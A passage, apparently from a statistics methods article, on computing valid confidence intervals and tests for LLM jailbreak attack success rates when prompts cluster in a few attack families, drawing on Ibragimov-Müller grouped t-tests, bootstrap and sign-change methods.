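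Real data can be just as difficult for the t-test. Müller drew samples from the incomes of US mortgage applicants, divided into 300 subpopulations by state, gender and type of loan. With 100 observations, the test's false rejection rate was below 10% in only about 40% of the subpopulations.

Comparing two models doesn't necessarily remove the skewness. Suppose a new model's attack success rate is 2 points lower than the old model's for 95% of families but 50 points higher for the other 5%. On average, the new model is 0.6 points worse. A sample of ten families has a 60% chance of including none from that 5%. All ten differences will then be close to 2 points in the new model's favour, and it will appear significantly safer on the t-test.

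### When a few families carry most of the failures

Suppose 5% of attack families succeed against a single model 80% of the time, and the rest never succeed. The true average attack success rate is 4%. The variance is finite, but the standard deviation between families is 17.4 percentage points, close to the maximum of 19.6 for that average, and the skewness is 4.1.

An evaluator draws ten families at random and writes enough prompts for each to measure its rate almost exactly. With probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, none of the ten breaks the model. All ten group estimates are then zero, as are their mean and standard deviation, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. If exactly one family breaks the model, the estimate is 8% and the interval extends 18 points to either side, which includes the true rate of 4%. The interval also includes 4% in almost every sample with two or more such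 families. Its coverage is therefore about 40% instead of 95%, and nearly all its errors make the model look too safe.

Using more families improves coverage, but not steadily. The coverage figures below come from direct calculation for the same population of attacks, with one group per family.

| Families sampled | Chance that none breaks the model | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
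| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 40 | 13% | 87% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 95% |
| 61 | 4.4% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 88% |

The sudden drop at 61 families comes from samples that contain exactly one successful attack, which make up about 14% of all samples. Their upper limit is (80%/q) × (1 + cv), which is just above 4% for 60 families and just below it for 61, so they all become misses at once. With 100 families, a one-sided 95% upper limit is too low 11.8% of the time, while a lower limit is too high only 1.1% of the time. The skewness formula predicts 9.5% and 0.5%, both somewhat below the actual rates.

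Ibragimov and Müller avoid the zero-width interval by setting t to zero when all the group estimates are equal. The test then rejects nothing, and the interval for a success rate runs from 0% to 100%. This is safe but uninformative, and it gives no protection once the estimates differ at all. If nine families score zero and one scores 1%, the upper limit is 0.33%. An evaluator who sees no failures needs a bound based on the number of families rather than on the spread of their scores.

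The test has the opposite weakness when the sample does include a dangerous family. If only one family has a success rate above zero, t is again exactly 1 against a null hypothesis of zero, however high that rate is and however many families the benchmark contains. One harmful response is enough to reject a rate of exactly zero without a t-test, but the same effect weakens tests of more realistic values. In the earlier example with eight attack families, Model A's average rate of 10% gave t = 1.38 against a promised rate of 5%. If the most successful attack had worked 80% of the time instead of 34%, the average would have risen to 15.75%, but t would have fallen to 1.16, which is weaker evidence that the developer had broken the promise.

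### Why more prompts from the same families don't help

Extra prompts don't average out the strength of the attack, which the whole family shares. In the population with an average rate of 4%, a group estimate based on one prompt per family is either 0 or 1 and has a skewness of 4.7. With infinitely many prompts per family, the estimate equals the family's true rate, and the skewness is still 4.1. The chance that ten families all score zero falls only from 66% to 60%.

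A group's average becomes closer to normal as the group includes more families. The average of f independent families has a skewness of 4.1/√f, so reducing it to 1.0 takes about 17 families per group, or 136 for a benchmark with eight groups. Regrouping existing families helps less. A set of 40 families contains no successful attack 13% of the time, and the interval then has zero width however the evaluator groups them.

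Ordinary clustered standard errors have the same problem. Ibragimov and Müller point out that the overall estimate is typically a weighted average of the group estimates. If there are only a few groups and their estimates aren't normal, the overall estimate won't be normal either. Resampling methods don't help with an all-zero sample, because they only reuse the families in it.

### Müller's more robust t-test

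Müller (2025) proposes a test for skewed and moderately heavy-tailed data. The test models the most extreme observations (by default, the eight largest and eight smallest) using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima and minima. It treats the average of the remaining observations as approximately normal. Its main assumption is that the tails roughly follow a Pareto distribution.

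Removing the largest values from a right-skewed population lowers the mean of what remains by an amount that depends on the shape of the tail, which eight observations are too few to estimate reliably. Müller therefore computed a rejection rule that keeps the false rejection rate at or very near its nominal level over a wide range of tail shapes, rather than relying on an estimate of the tail. The rule rejects less readily when the extreme values are large or far apart, since wide gaps between them suggest that the population contains still larger values that the sample missed.

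With 50 observations, this test rejects the true mean of the log-normal population 3.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary t-test. For the Pareto population, the rates are 5.2% and 13.6%. The test still rejects too often for the mixture, at 12.2% with 50 observations and 7.9% with 100. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, where the ordinary confidence intervals were already valid, this test's intervals are more than 40% longer.

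Müller recommends the default test for at least 50 independent clusters or observations. A second version models only the four most extreme values at each end and works with as few as 25. With 25 observations, its false rejection rate is 4.3% for the log-normal population, 7.3% for the Pareto and 9.3% for the mixture. Neither version suits a benchmark with eight or ten attack families, since the default sets aside sixteen observations before it computes an average. An evaluator with 50 or more independent jailbreak templates could apply the default test to the template scores without forming larger groups. The sample would still need to include some successful attacks, and a sample of 50 families from the population above has a 7.7% chance of including none.

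A large number of observations doesn't guarantee that the ordinary test is reliable. Müller gives the example of 5,000 observations from a population in which 99% of values are exactly zero. Only about 50 of them provide information about the size of the nonzero values, so the tail can cause as much trouble as in a sample of 50. A benchmark with 5,000 independent families would have the same problem if only 1% of them ever caused the model to fail.

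Unequal cluster sizes can create heavy tails even when no individual score is extreme. In an average over items, each family contributes the sum of its items' deviations from the mean, so one very large family can contribute more than dozens of small ones. Müller showed this in wage regressions on US survey data, clustered by 308 metropolitan areas whose samples ranged from 42 to 6,163 people. None of the variables had heavy tails, but standard methods rejected the true coefficient far too often. Müller's test did better but also fell short of the stated level. The plain average of group scores gives large families no extra weight, another reason to prefer it when the sizes reflect only how many prompts someone wrote.

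Any such method has to assume something about the tails. Müller cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which shows that an analyst who assumes only that a population's moments exist can learn nothing about its mean from a sample of any size, because a tiny probability of an enormous value could always change the mean. Assuming Pareto-like tails avoids this problem, and so does knowing upper and lower limits for the values. Attack success rates have such limits, so valid intervals for an average rate are possible even with extreme skewness. Unbounded measures of cost or severity need a different assumption about the tails.

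### Can evaluators estimate how heavy the tail is?

An evaluator who could measure the tail could decide whether to trust the t-test or correct for the problem. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tried to measure it for toxicity scores. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier called Detoxify gave every completion a toxicity probability between 0 and 1. Zhou then used the highest scores to estimate the parameter ξ, which equals 1/ζ for power laws. A ξ of zero means a light tail, like an exponential distribution's, and a ξ of one half or more means infinite variance.

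The first estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. The highest would imply infinite average toxicity, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. Zhou traced the problem to a cluster of completions that scored just below 1. After a logit transformation, log(x/(1 − x)), which removes the upper limit, the estimates from the top 1% of scores were between −0.18 and 0.00, so the tails were light.

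Small samples produced another false result. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's input appeared to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The choice of threshold mattered too. One pair of models seemed to have different tails when Zhou used the top 3% of scores, but not at any of the other four thresholds. When the same completions were scored by how improbable they were under another model, the scores didn't fit the assumed tail distribution at all.

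Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model. If the threshold is the top 5%, each model needs more than 31,000 prompts. The calculation assumes independent observations, so related prompts would require more. An evaluator would need a comparable number of attack families to learn about the tail of their distribution. Ten or twenty families can't show whether a rare and much more dangerous kind of attack exists.

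Fitting a tail is more realistic with large household surveys. *Assessing the Statistical Significance of Inequality Differences* (Herault and Jenkins, 2025) compared several methods on UK income data from 1977 to 2018. Two of them replaced the highest incomes with a fitted Pareto distribution, which also allows for incomes beyond those in the sample. The grouped t-test, with households split into groups at random, gave much the same results for changes in inequality as conventional standard errors. Combining the fitted tail with conventional formulas gave a larger number of statistically significant changes, especially from the late 1980s onwards. The true changes are unknown, so the comparison can't show which method had the right error rate.

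Other researchers estimate how often rare failures occur rather than the shape of the tail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes an efficient way to estimate the probability that a model produces harmful outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses failures that depend on the prompt. It notes that adversarial search can find extreme failures but does not show how probable they are under a given distribution of prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, converts random draws from a known normal distribution into prompts, so it can search for severe failures and still estimate their probability. This could reveal dangerous prompts that a small random sample would miss. The estimate is still only as relevant as the chosen distribution of prompts, and no such distribution is available for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

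### What transformations do to the target

Analysts often transform skewed data before running the test. The logit transformation stretches differences near zero, so a few high rates no longer dominate the average. For Model A's eight attack families, the average logit corresponds to a rate of 7.3%, with a 95% interval from 3.4% to 15.2%. The untransformed test gave an average of 10% and an interval from 1.4% to 18.6%.

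The new interval has a lower upper limit and cannot go below zero, but it estimates a different quantity. If the logits are symmetric, that quantity is the median family's success rate. The expected share of harmful responses depends on the mean, which is higher than the median when rates are skewed to the right. Müller stresses that there is no robust way to convert an interval for the mean of log income into one for mean income, and the same applies here. An evaluator who reports 15.2% as an upper limit on the average attack success rate makes the model look safer by changing the quantity being estimated.

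Families with no failures cause a further problem, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. A usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each family's counts, but this adjustment is arbitrary and can heavily affect the result. Suppose nine of ten families score zero and the tenth scores 80%, so the plain average is 8%. The average logit then corresponds to a rate of 3.2% with 25 prompts per family, but 1.0% with 100 prompts per family and the same scores.

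Transformations are more useful for comparisons, where the aim is often to estimate a proportional effect. In the earlier example, Model B's advantage over Model A ranged from 1 to 12 points, which gave t = 2.86. The relative advantage was much more consistent, with Model B's attack success rate between 50% and 75% of Model A's in every family. A t-test on the logarithms of these ratios gives t = 9.7 and shows that a typical attack succeeds 39% less often against Model B, with an interval from 31% to 45%. This result supports a claim about relative safety, but it doesn't measure how many harmful responses remain.

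Trimming extreme families changes the target too. Without its highest rate, 34%, Model A's average falls from 10% to 6.6%. Dropping that rate would make sense if it came from a faulty judge or a scoring error. Müller contrasts methods that treat extreme observations as contamination with those that treat them as part of the population, and says the right view depends on the application. In a safety evaluation, an attack that really works belongs to the population of interest. The median removes the influence of extreme families altogether, but the median attack success rate is zero for the model that fails 80% of the time against one attack family in twenty.

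## How many groups should there be, and which prompts go together?

If the prompt families are independent and the score is a plain average, the evaluator should usually make each family its own group. Related families, such as variants of one jailbreak, belong in the same group. More groups give the test more power (a better chance of rejecting a false value) but require more of the families to be independent.

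### What extra groups are worth

The table compares the grouped t-test with a test that uses the true variance and the normal cut-off of 1.96. The comparison assumes that the group estimates are normally distributed and equally noisy. The power losses for 4, 8 and 16 groups come from Ibragimov and Müller, and the other entries follow from the same assumptions.

| Groups | 5% cut-off for t | Average interval width, relative to a known variance | Largest loss of power, in percentage points |
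|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 5.2 | 73 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.50 | 32 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.12 | 10 |
| 16 | 2.13 | 1.07 | 5.8 |

Suppose an analyst who knows the variance has an 80% chance of detecting a certain difference between two models. The grouped t-test would detect it 48% of the time with four groups, 67% with eight and 74% with sixteen. Going from four groups to eight therefore improves the chance of detection a lot, but adding groups beyond sixteen improves it very little.

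Using more groups can raise the false rejection rate when the data are dependent. One of Ibragimov and Müller's simulations used a regression on 128 consecutive observations with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours. The nominal 5% test rejected the true value 5.3% of the time with four groups, 7.0% with eight and 10.2% with sixteen. After correction for these differences, its power was 72%, 88% and 91%, respectively.

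When the observations in that simulation were independent, power fell from 54% with eight groups to 50% with sixteen. Each of the sixteen groups had only eight observations for estimating five coefficients. Estimating an average score takes far less data per group, but the same problem could arise if an evaluator fits a regression in each group to adjust for prompt length or language.

### Why the scores can't decide the number of groups

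Suppose eight jailbreak templates come in four pairs. The evaluator is confident that the pairs are independent of each other but unsure about the two templates within a pair. Making each pair a group is safe. Eight groups of one template each would give more power if all the templates are independent, so the evaluator may want to use a preliminary test to choose between four groups and eight.

Ibragimov and Müller's efficiency result, described earlier, rules this out. A rule that gains power when the templates are independent must reject true values too often in some cases where the templates are related.

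Suppose the estimates from eight templates, arranged in four pairs, are normally distributed. An evaluator treats each template as its own group unless a 5% F-test finds that paired templates resemble each other, in which case each pair becomes a group. If all eight templates are independent, the t-test then has a false rejection rate of 4.8% and nearly the full power of eight groups. If the correlation within pairs is 0.6, the F-test detects it only 31% of the time, and the t-test's false rejection rate is about 11%, compared with 13% when always using eight groups and 5% when always using four.

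Trying both groupings and reporting the smaller p-value is also invalid. Even if all eight templates are independent, this raises the false rejection rate from 5% to 7.6%.

The evaluator should therefore fix the groups before seeing any scores, using records of where each prompt came from. Using an older model's results on the same prompts is also risky, because an attack that works well against one model often works well against another. If the evaluator used those results to give every group a similar mix of strong and weak attacks, the groups would look too much alike. In the earlier example with eight attack families, pairing Model A's strongest attacks with its weakest gives a standard error of 2.7 points, while pairing attacks of similar strength gives 4.5.

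Cao, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters*, developed a method that does use data to choose the number of groups. It requires a known distance between observations, such as the distance between voting districts on a map. An algorithm sorts nearby observations into two groups, then three, and so on up to a maximum. The analyst then fits a model of the dependence between observations, uses it to predict the false rejection rate and power of each grouping, and chooses the most powerful grouping whose predicted false rejection rate is at most 5%.

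The method is compatible with the efficiency result because it makes the stronger assumption that dependence fades with distance and that every candidate grouping would have been valid if the analyst had fixed it in advance. The data are used only to choose among these valid groupings. Cao and colleagues still recommend a small maximum number of groups, which they set at eight for 205 districts in Afghanistan. With more groups, false rejections typically increase while the gains in power quickly shrink.

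An evaluator could try this with distances between the prompts' embeddings. Setting the distance between prompts from the same template to zero would keep them in one group. However, the method's conditions exclude data in which most observations are close together and the rest are far apart, as in a benchmark with 500 variants of one template and a few dozen miscellaneous attacks. Prompts with very different wording may also get past the same safeguard, and the embedding distance would then not reflect their dependence.

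### Four ways to group one benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 40 jailbreak templates, five from each of eight attack types. The evaluator applies every template to many requests from the same eight harm categories, and each template is a prompt family. The templates' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and attack type explains 30% of their variance. With enough prompts to make other noise negligible, the true standard error is 2.3 points for a claim about attack types in general and 1.3 points for a claim about these eight types only.

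| Grouping | Groups | Typical calculated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| By harm category | 8 | Depends only on gaps between harm categories |
| By attack type | 8 | 2.3 points |
| Whole templates at random | 8 | 1.6 points |
| One template of each attack type per group | 5 | 1.3 points |

Grouping by harm category puts prompts from every template in all eight groups, so the groups aren't independent for a claim about attacks. If each template works equally well in every category, the choice of templates doesn't affect the spread between groups. The remaining spread comes from differences between harm categories, which aren't sampling error if the categories are a fixed list. Each group average may look normally distributed, since it combines 40 templates, but that doesn't correct an error that all the groups share.

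Grouping by attack type keeps related templates together, so independence between groups is most plausible with this grouping. It is the right choice for claims about attack types in general. As with single families, the groups have a common centre only if the types are random draws from a wider population, and the draws must be roughly normal.

Randomly allocating whole templates to groups gives every group the same expected score and mixes several attack types in each group, which makes the averages closer to normal. But it also splits templates of the same type across groups, so the group averages are correlated. In this example the correlation is about 0.14, and a nominal 5% test of a claim about attack types in general would reject a true value about 16% of the time. Random allocation is safe for such a claim only if scores from templates of the same type are no more alike than scores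 from templates of different types.

For a claim about these eight types only, the best grouping puts one template of each type in each of five groups. The differences between types then affect all the groups equally and drop out of the standard error, as they should. If the harm categories are also a fixed list, every group should contain them in the same proportions.

The right grouping depends on the claim, even when the data are the same. Ibragimov and Müller give the example of a random sample of US households from 12 regions. Ordinary standard errors are right for a claim about labour supply in the current US population. A general claim about labour supply also covers households in other circumstances, so the analyst should treat the 12 regions as the sample and use them as groups.

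### Why a family must stay whole

Splitting a family into smaller groups makes the evidence look stronger even though no new prompts have been tested. Model A's eight attack families had an average success rate of 10%, and the test against the developer's promised 5% gave a p-value of 0.21. Suppose the evaluator cuts each family of 100 prompts into two halves with the same success rate and treats the halves as 16 groups. The standard error falls from 3.6 to 2.5 points, and the p-value falls to about 0.06. Cutting each family into quarters gives 32 groups and a p-value of 0.007, although there are still only eight independent attacks.

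### When attack types cross harm categories

Many benchmarks run the same requests through every attack, so a prompt belongs both to an attack and to a request. Grouping all prompts that share either one would put every prompt in a single group. The usual compromise is to group by whichever matters more for the claim and accept some dependence between groups from the other.

One of Ibragimov and Müller's simulations follows 50 individuals for 25 years and uses blocks of consecutive years as groups. Every individual therefore appears in every group, just as every request appears under every attack. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test of a regression coefficient rejected the true value.

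| Persistence of individual effects from year to year | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.9 | 6.0% | 9.8% | 17.1% |

The test still worked well when persistence was moderate. But a request's effect doesn't fade between attacks, so a benchmark with few requests is closer to the case in the last row.

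An evaluator can remove the overlap between groups by giving each attack its own seed prompts. In the benchmark with eleven attacks and 264 seeds, running every seed through every attack takes 2,904 prompts. If attacks explain 10% of the variance in scores, seeds 20% and everything else 70%, as assumed earlier, this gives a standard error of 4.0 points for a claim about attacks in general. Assigning 24 different seeds to each attack, spread evenly over the hazards, takes 264 prompts, one eleventh as many, and raises the standard error only to 4.5 points.

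The same step reduces precision much more when there are few seeds. With ten seeds and ten attacks, each attack would keep just one seed, and the standard error would rise from 7.7 to 12.6 points. Writing new requests is better in that case. An evaluator who has already run the full benchmark can still use this design by discarding some combinations, but has to choose which ones to discard without looking at the scores.

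### Merging families adds no information

Forty independent prompt families of equal size give the same average score whether the evaluator treats them as 40 groups or merges them into eight groups of five. With eight groups, the confidence interval is about 14% wider on average, because a standard error estimated from eight group averages is less precise, so the t-test uses a higher cut-off.

It may seem that merging at least helps with skewness, since an average of five families is closer to normal than a single family. But the error in a one-sided limit depends on the skewness of the group estimates divided by the square root of the number of groups. If G families have skewness γ and the evaluator merges them in sets of f, this ratio is

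(γ/√f) / √(G/f) = γ/√G.

The f cancels, so to this approximation merging changes nothing.

Merging families also doesn't help if the benchmark has missed the dangerous attacks. In the earlier example, where 5% of families break the model, there is a 0.13 probability that 40 families include none of them. All eight merged groups then score zero too.

Merging families is still useful if some are related, if some are too small to produce an estimate, or if their sizes are very unequal and the target is the average over items. Random merging does not protect against an unknown link between two families, because the two will usually end up in different groups.

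### Different random groupings give different results

Merging at random also makes the result depend on chance, so two evaluators with identical scores could easily disagree about whether a difference is significant. For the comparison of Models A and B, the eight attack families gave a p-value of 0.02. There are 105 ways to merge eight families into four pairs. Model B's average advantage is 3.6 points in all of them, but the p-value ranges from 0.03 to 0.10, with a median of 0.06. It is below 0.05 in only 34 of the 105 pairings.

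Herault and Jenkins (2025), in *The T-Statistic Approach to Inference for Inequality Indices*, call this problem grouping variability. They simulated samples from three income distributions and tested whether each pair differed in inequality, using two inequality indices and sample sizes from 200 to 50,000. For each of the 36 comparisons, they randomly regrouped the same data 1,000 times. With four groups, there were 21 comparisons in which the test rejected equality at the 5% level under some regroupings but not others. This happened in 13 comparisons with eight groups and in 12 with twelve groups.

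Large samples didn't eliminate the problem. In one comparison, each sample contained 10,000 incomes and the true Gini coefficients (a measure of inequality) were 0.289 and 0.269. The conventional test rejected the hypothesis that the coefficients were equal, but with eight groups, different regroupings gave conflicting results and the median p-value was above 0.05.

A random grouping fixed in advance still gives a valid test if the units are independent. The 5% error rate holds over repeated studies, but another random grouping of the same data may give a different result. Herault and Jenkins compare this to filling in missing survey answers with a single random guess. Statisticians usually fill in the missing answers several times and add the variation between the versions to the error bar.

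Herault and Jenkins considered rejecting equality only if the test rejected it under every regrouping, but that left undecided the many cases where only some regroupings did. Using the median p-value gave the same conclusion as the conventional test in 105 of 108 comparisons. The median was also stable in the eight-group comparisons, where 100 regroupings led to the same conclusions as 1,000. They leave the properties of the median rule for further research, and its agreement with the conventional test doesn't establish its error rate.

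In a stricter version, the evaluator doubles the median p-value and compares the result with 0.05. If each regrouping has at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting a true value, the chance that at least half of them reject it is guaranteed to be at most 5%. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) uses a general form of this rule, which multiplies the k-th smallest of U p-values by U/k. For Models A and B, the doubled median is 0.12.

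Other work measures or limits how much results vary between random splits. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) estimates how far the p-value might rise if another researcher used different splits of the same data. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) proposes adding splits one after another until the remaining randomness is small. It also advises investigating extreme splits if the mean and the median give materially different results. In a safety benchmark, such a difference would probably come from one or two attacks with unusually high success rates.

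Herault and Jenkins note that repeated regrouping makes the method slow, which removes one of its advantages. This matters less for a safety score, since regrouping stored scores requires no new responses from the model. Using one group per family removes the need to regroup, because there is only one such grouping.

### What carries over from income data

Research on inequality tends to favour using few groups. In *Assumption-light and computationally cheap inference on inequality measures by sample splitting*, Midões and de Crombrugghe (2023) compared two simulated income distributions with different tails but the same Theil index, another measure of inequality. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test wrongly found a difference.

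| Incomes per sample | 4 groups | 8 groups | 12 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1% | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 6.2% |

Midões and de Crombrugghe recommend eight groups for samples below 10,000, and four for larger samples if avoiding false rejections is the priority. Tests on a single population did worse. These tests too often concluded that inequality was below its true value, and going from two groups to four doubled the excess error rate. The researchers also tried combining repeated random splits. Their preliminary results showed more power, but the false rejection rate seemed to require a correction for bias.

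Much of this advice doesn't apply to an average attack success rate. Inequality indices are nonlinear, and small samples tend to underestimate them because they miss the highest incomes. Using more groups makes each group smaller, which increases the bias, and averaging over the groups can't remove it. The average of yes/no scores doesn't have this bias, even when the groups are small. The preference for few groups could still matter if an evaluator compares nonlinear measures, such as the ratio of two models' success rates or the rate of the strongest attack.

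The problem of missed extremes does apply here, because a benchmark without the rare but effective attacks makes a model look safer than it is, however few groups the evaluator uses.

The most serious mistake would be to copy the random split. Midões and de Crombrugghe write that random splitting makes the groups independent by construction, which is reasonable for a random sample of households. But if an evaluator randomly divided Model A's 800 prompts into eight groups, each group would contain about a dozen prompts from every attack family. The standard error would typically be about 1.06 points, as if all 800 prompts were independent, instead of the 3.6 points obtained by keeping each family in one group.

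## How does it compare with other methods for few groups?

For a plain average over prompt families of equal size, several alternatives are closely related to the grouped t-test, and some give exactly the same answer. The methods differ more when families vary in size, family scores are far from normal, or the analyst uses information from outside the benchmark. The table shows the 95% intervals that six methods give for Model A, whose attack success rate averages 10% across eight families of 100 prompts each.

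| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped t-test | Spread of the eight rates, with a t cut-off | 1.4% to 18.6% |
| Clustered standard error | Spread of the eight rates, with a normal cut-off | 3.4% to 16.6% |
| Cluster bootstrap | Repeated draws of eight families with replacement | about 5% to 17.5% |
| Sign-change test | Random sign flips of each family's deviation | 4% to 19% |
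| Bayesian beta-binomial model | The eight rates plus a prior for how much families differ | about 9% to 37% |
| Borrowed intraclass correlation of 0.1 | Earlier data on how much families differ | 3.1% to 16.9% |

With only 5 to 15 families, a method's quality depends on how often its intervals contain the true rate, and a narrow interval isn't a sign of a better method.

### Clustered standard errors

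When the families are of equal size, the basic clustered standard error is the grouped one multiplied by √((q − 1)/q), or 3.4 points for Model A instead of 3.6. An analyst who follows large-sample theory then multiplies this standard error by 1.96 instead of 2.36. If the family scores are normal and equally noisy, this test rejects a true value whenever a t variable with q − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 1.96 × √((q − 1)/q) in absolute value.

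| Families | False rejection rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 8 | 11% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 15 | 8% |

The clustered variance's tendency to come out too small is easy to correct. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes three versions that do this in different ways. For an average over families of equal size, all three equal s²/q, the squared standard error of the grouped t-test. An analyst who also takes the cut-off from Student's t distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom is running the grouped t-test, so Bakirov and Székely's theorem covers the result.

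The three versions give different standard errors when families differ in size. Suppose again that Model A's weakest family, with a 34% attack success rate, has 500 prompts instead of 100, so that the average over items is 18%. The standard errors are then 7.7, 9.1 and 11.0 points. The large family pulls the average towards itself, which makes its own deviation look too small, and the versions with larger standard errors correct for this more strongly. Most researchers use the version that gives 7.7 points. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, simulations suggest that the version that gives 11.0 points here usually produces the most reliable tests, although it sometimes rejects too rarely. An evaluator who reports the plain average of family scores doesn't have to choose between the versions.

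Economists mostly use clustered standard errors in regressions, where the t cut-off needs a separate justification. According to Hagemann's *Permutation Inference with a Finite Number of Heterogeneous Clusters*, Bester, Conley and Hansen showed in 2011 that the t cut-off is valid for certain numbers of clusters and significance levels if the explanatory variables have very similar distributions in every cluster. In a regression that adjusts attack success for prompt length, prompt lengths would need to have very similar distributions in every attack family. The grouped t-test doesn't need this similarity because it runs a separate regression in each group, but every group must then contain enough data to estimate the adjustment.

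### Resampling whole families

The cluster bootstrap draws families at random with replacement until it has as many as the original benchmark, computes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. With eight families, 34% of the resamples leave out Model A's weakest family, while others include it three or four times. The interval runs from about 5% to 17.5%. It reflects the skew in the rates better than the t interval, but it is narrower because the bootstrap variance is biased downward, like that of the basic clustered standard error, and the method does not adjust for the small number of families.

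Qiu measured the method's coverage on GSM-Symbolic, the mathematics benchmark with many variants of each problem template. With 100 problems from 50 templates, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score 97% of the time. Coverage fell to 93% with 20 templates and to 85% with 10.

The last figure is close to what theory predicts. The ten templates came from three difficulty levels, with four, three and three templates. If the bootstrap resamples within levels, its variance averages only 70% of the correct value. A t distribution with seven degrees of freedom then gives coverage of about 85%.

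Results were worse on SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are code repositories. For 40 tasks, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width.

The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller introduced in 2008, keeps every family and changes the scores instead. To test whether the true rate is μ₀, the analyst computes each item's deviation from μ₀, then flips a coin for each family to either keep the signs of all its deviations or reverse them all. The analyst repeats the coin flips many times, recomputing the average each time, and rejects μ₀ if the real average is further from it than at least 95% of the artificial ones.

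*Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends including this bootstrap among the methods for most clustered regressions, since it typically performs better there than resampling whole clusters. The usual theory assumes a growing number of clusters, but Canay, Santos and Shaikh, in *The Wild Bootstrap with a "Small" Number of "Large" Clusters*, studied a fixed number of clusters that grow in size. They proved that the simple version of the test then has a size between α − 2^(1−q) and α, where α is the stated level and q is the number of clusters. With eight clusters, a 5% test has a size between 4.2% and 5%. If the analyst divides the estimate by its clustered standard error, as is common, the size can exceed 5%, but by at most about 0.8 percentage points with eight or more clusters.

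These results require the explanatory variables to behave similarly in every cluster. An average score meets this condition because its only explanatory variable is a constant. The other conditions still apply, including that family averages are approximately normal with a common mean. The proof covers procedures that multiply deviations from the hypothesised value by +1 or −1, chosen by coin flip. Canay and colleagues warn that it doesn't extend to other common random weights or to deviations from the observed average.

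The conditions are hard to meet when two models answered different prompts. Each family then contains responses from only one model, so the variable identifying the model doesn't vary within a family. Canay and colleagues describe the same difficulty in policy studies where a whole state or school either receives a treatment or doesn't. The grouped t-test has a two-sample version for this case.

### Flipping the signs of family scores

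For a plain average of equal families, the simple wild bootstrap is the same as a sign-change test on the family scores. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. The analyst subtracts the value under test from each family score and averages the differences. With q families, there are 2^q ways to assign plus and minus signs to these differences, and the analyst recomputes the average for each one. The p-value is the share of assignments whose average is at least as far from zero as the original average.

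When two models answer the same prompts, flipping the sign of a family's difference is the same as swapping the models' names on that family. In the earlier comparison, Model B did better than Model A on all eight attack families, so only two of the 256 sign assignments give an average as far from zero as the real one: the original signs and all eight reversed. The p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.008, compared with 0.02 for the grouped t-test.

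This is the smallest p-value the test can give with eight groups. With q groups, the minimum is 2^(1−q), which is 0.0625 for five groups and 0.031 for six, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level with fewer than six. With exactly six, it rejects only if all six favour the same model, and its size is 3.1% rather than 5%. The grouped t-test can reject with as few as two groups, although its cut-off of 12.71 makes that rare.

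The sign-change test's 95% interval consists of all the values that the test doesn't reject. For Model B's advantage, it runs from 1.5 to 7.0 points, while the t interval runs from 0.6 to 6.6. The sign-change test gives a p-value of 0.18 for the developer's promised rate of 5%, so, like the t-test, it doesn't reject that rate.

The sign-change test requires only that the errors in the family scores be independent and symmetrically distributed, whereas the theorem behind the t-test also requires each error's distribution to be normal or a scale mixture of normals. In the earlier example, where half of all attacks succeed 10% of the time and half succeed 30% of the time, the t-test with eight groups rejected the true average 7.0% of the time. The sign-change test rejects it only when all eight attacks are of the same kind, which happens 0.8% of the time.

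*Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) states that the sign-change test requires the large-sample distribution of the cluster estimates to stay the same when signs are flipped. Skewed attack success rates violate this requirement. If a sample misses the few attack families that cause all the failures, the test rejects every rate above zero, so it gives the same false certainty as the t-test.

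Cai and colleagues say the Ibragimov-Müller method is generally less powerful than their sign-change test. That can't be true when the group scores are normal and equally noisy, because Ibragimov and Müller's efficiency result then applies to the sign-change test too. With unequal variances, either test can be more powerful. In the earlier noise-free case, where a new model improves equally on some of eight attack families and not at all on the rest, the t-test gives a significant result once four families improve, while the sign-change test requires six. But a single very large improvement, like the 12-point one in the example, inflates the t-test's standard error and affects the sign-change test less when all the other differences point the same way.

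When families differ in size, the sign-change test gives larger ones more weight, because Cai and colleagues multiply each deviation by the square root of the number of observations in its cluster. If Model A's weakest family had 500 prompts, the interval would be centred on about 13%, between the plain average of 10% and the item average of 18%. This weighting makes sense if the true value is the same in every cluster and larger clusters measure it more precisely, but not if attacks really differ in strength.

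### Permutations when the models saw different prompts

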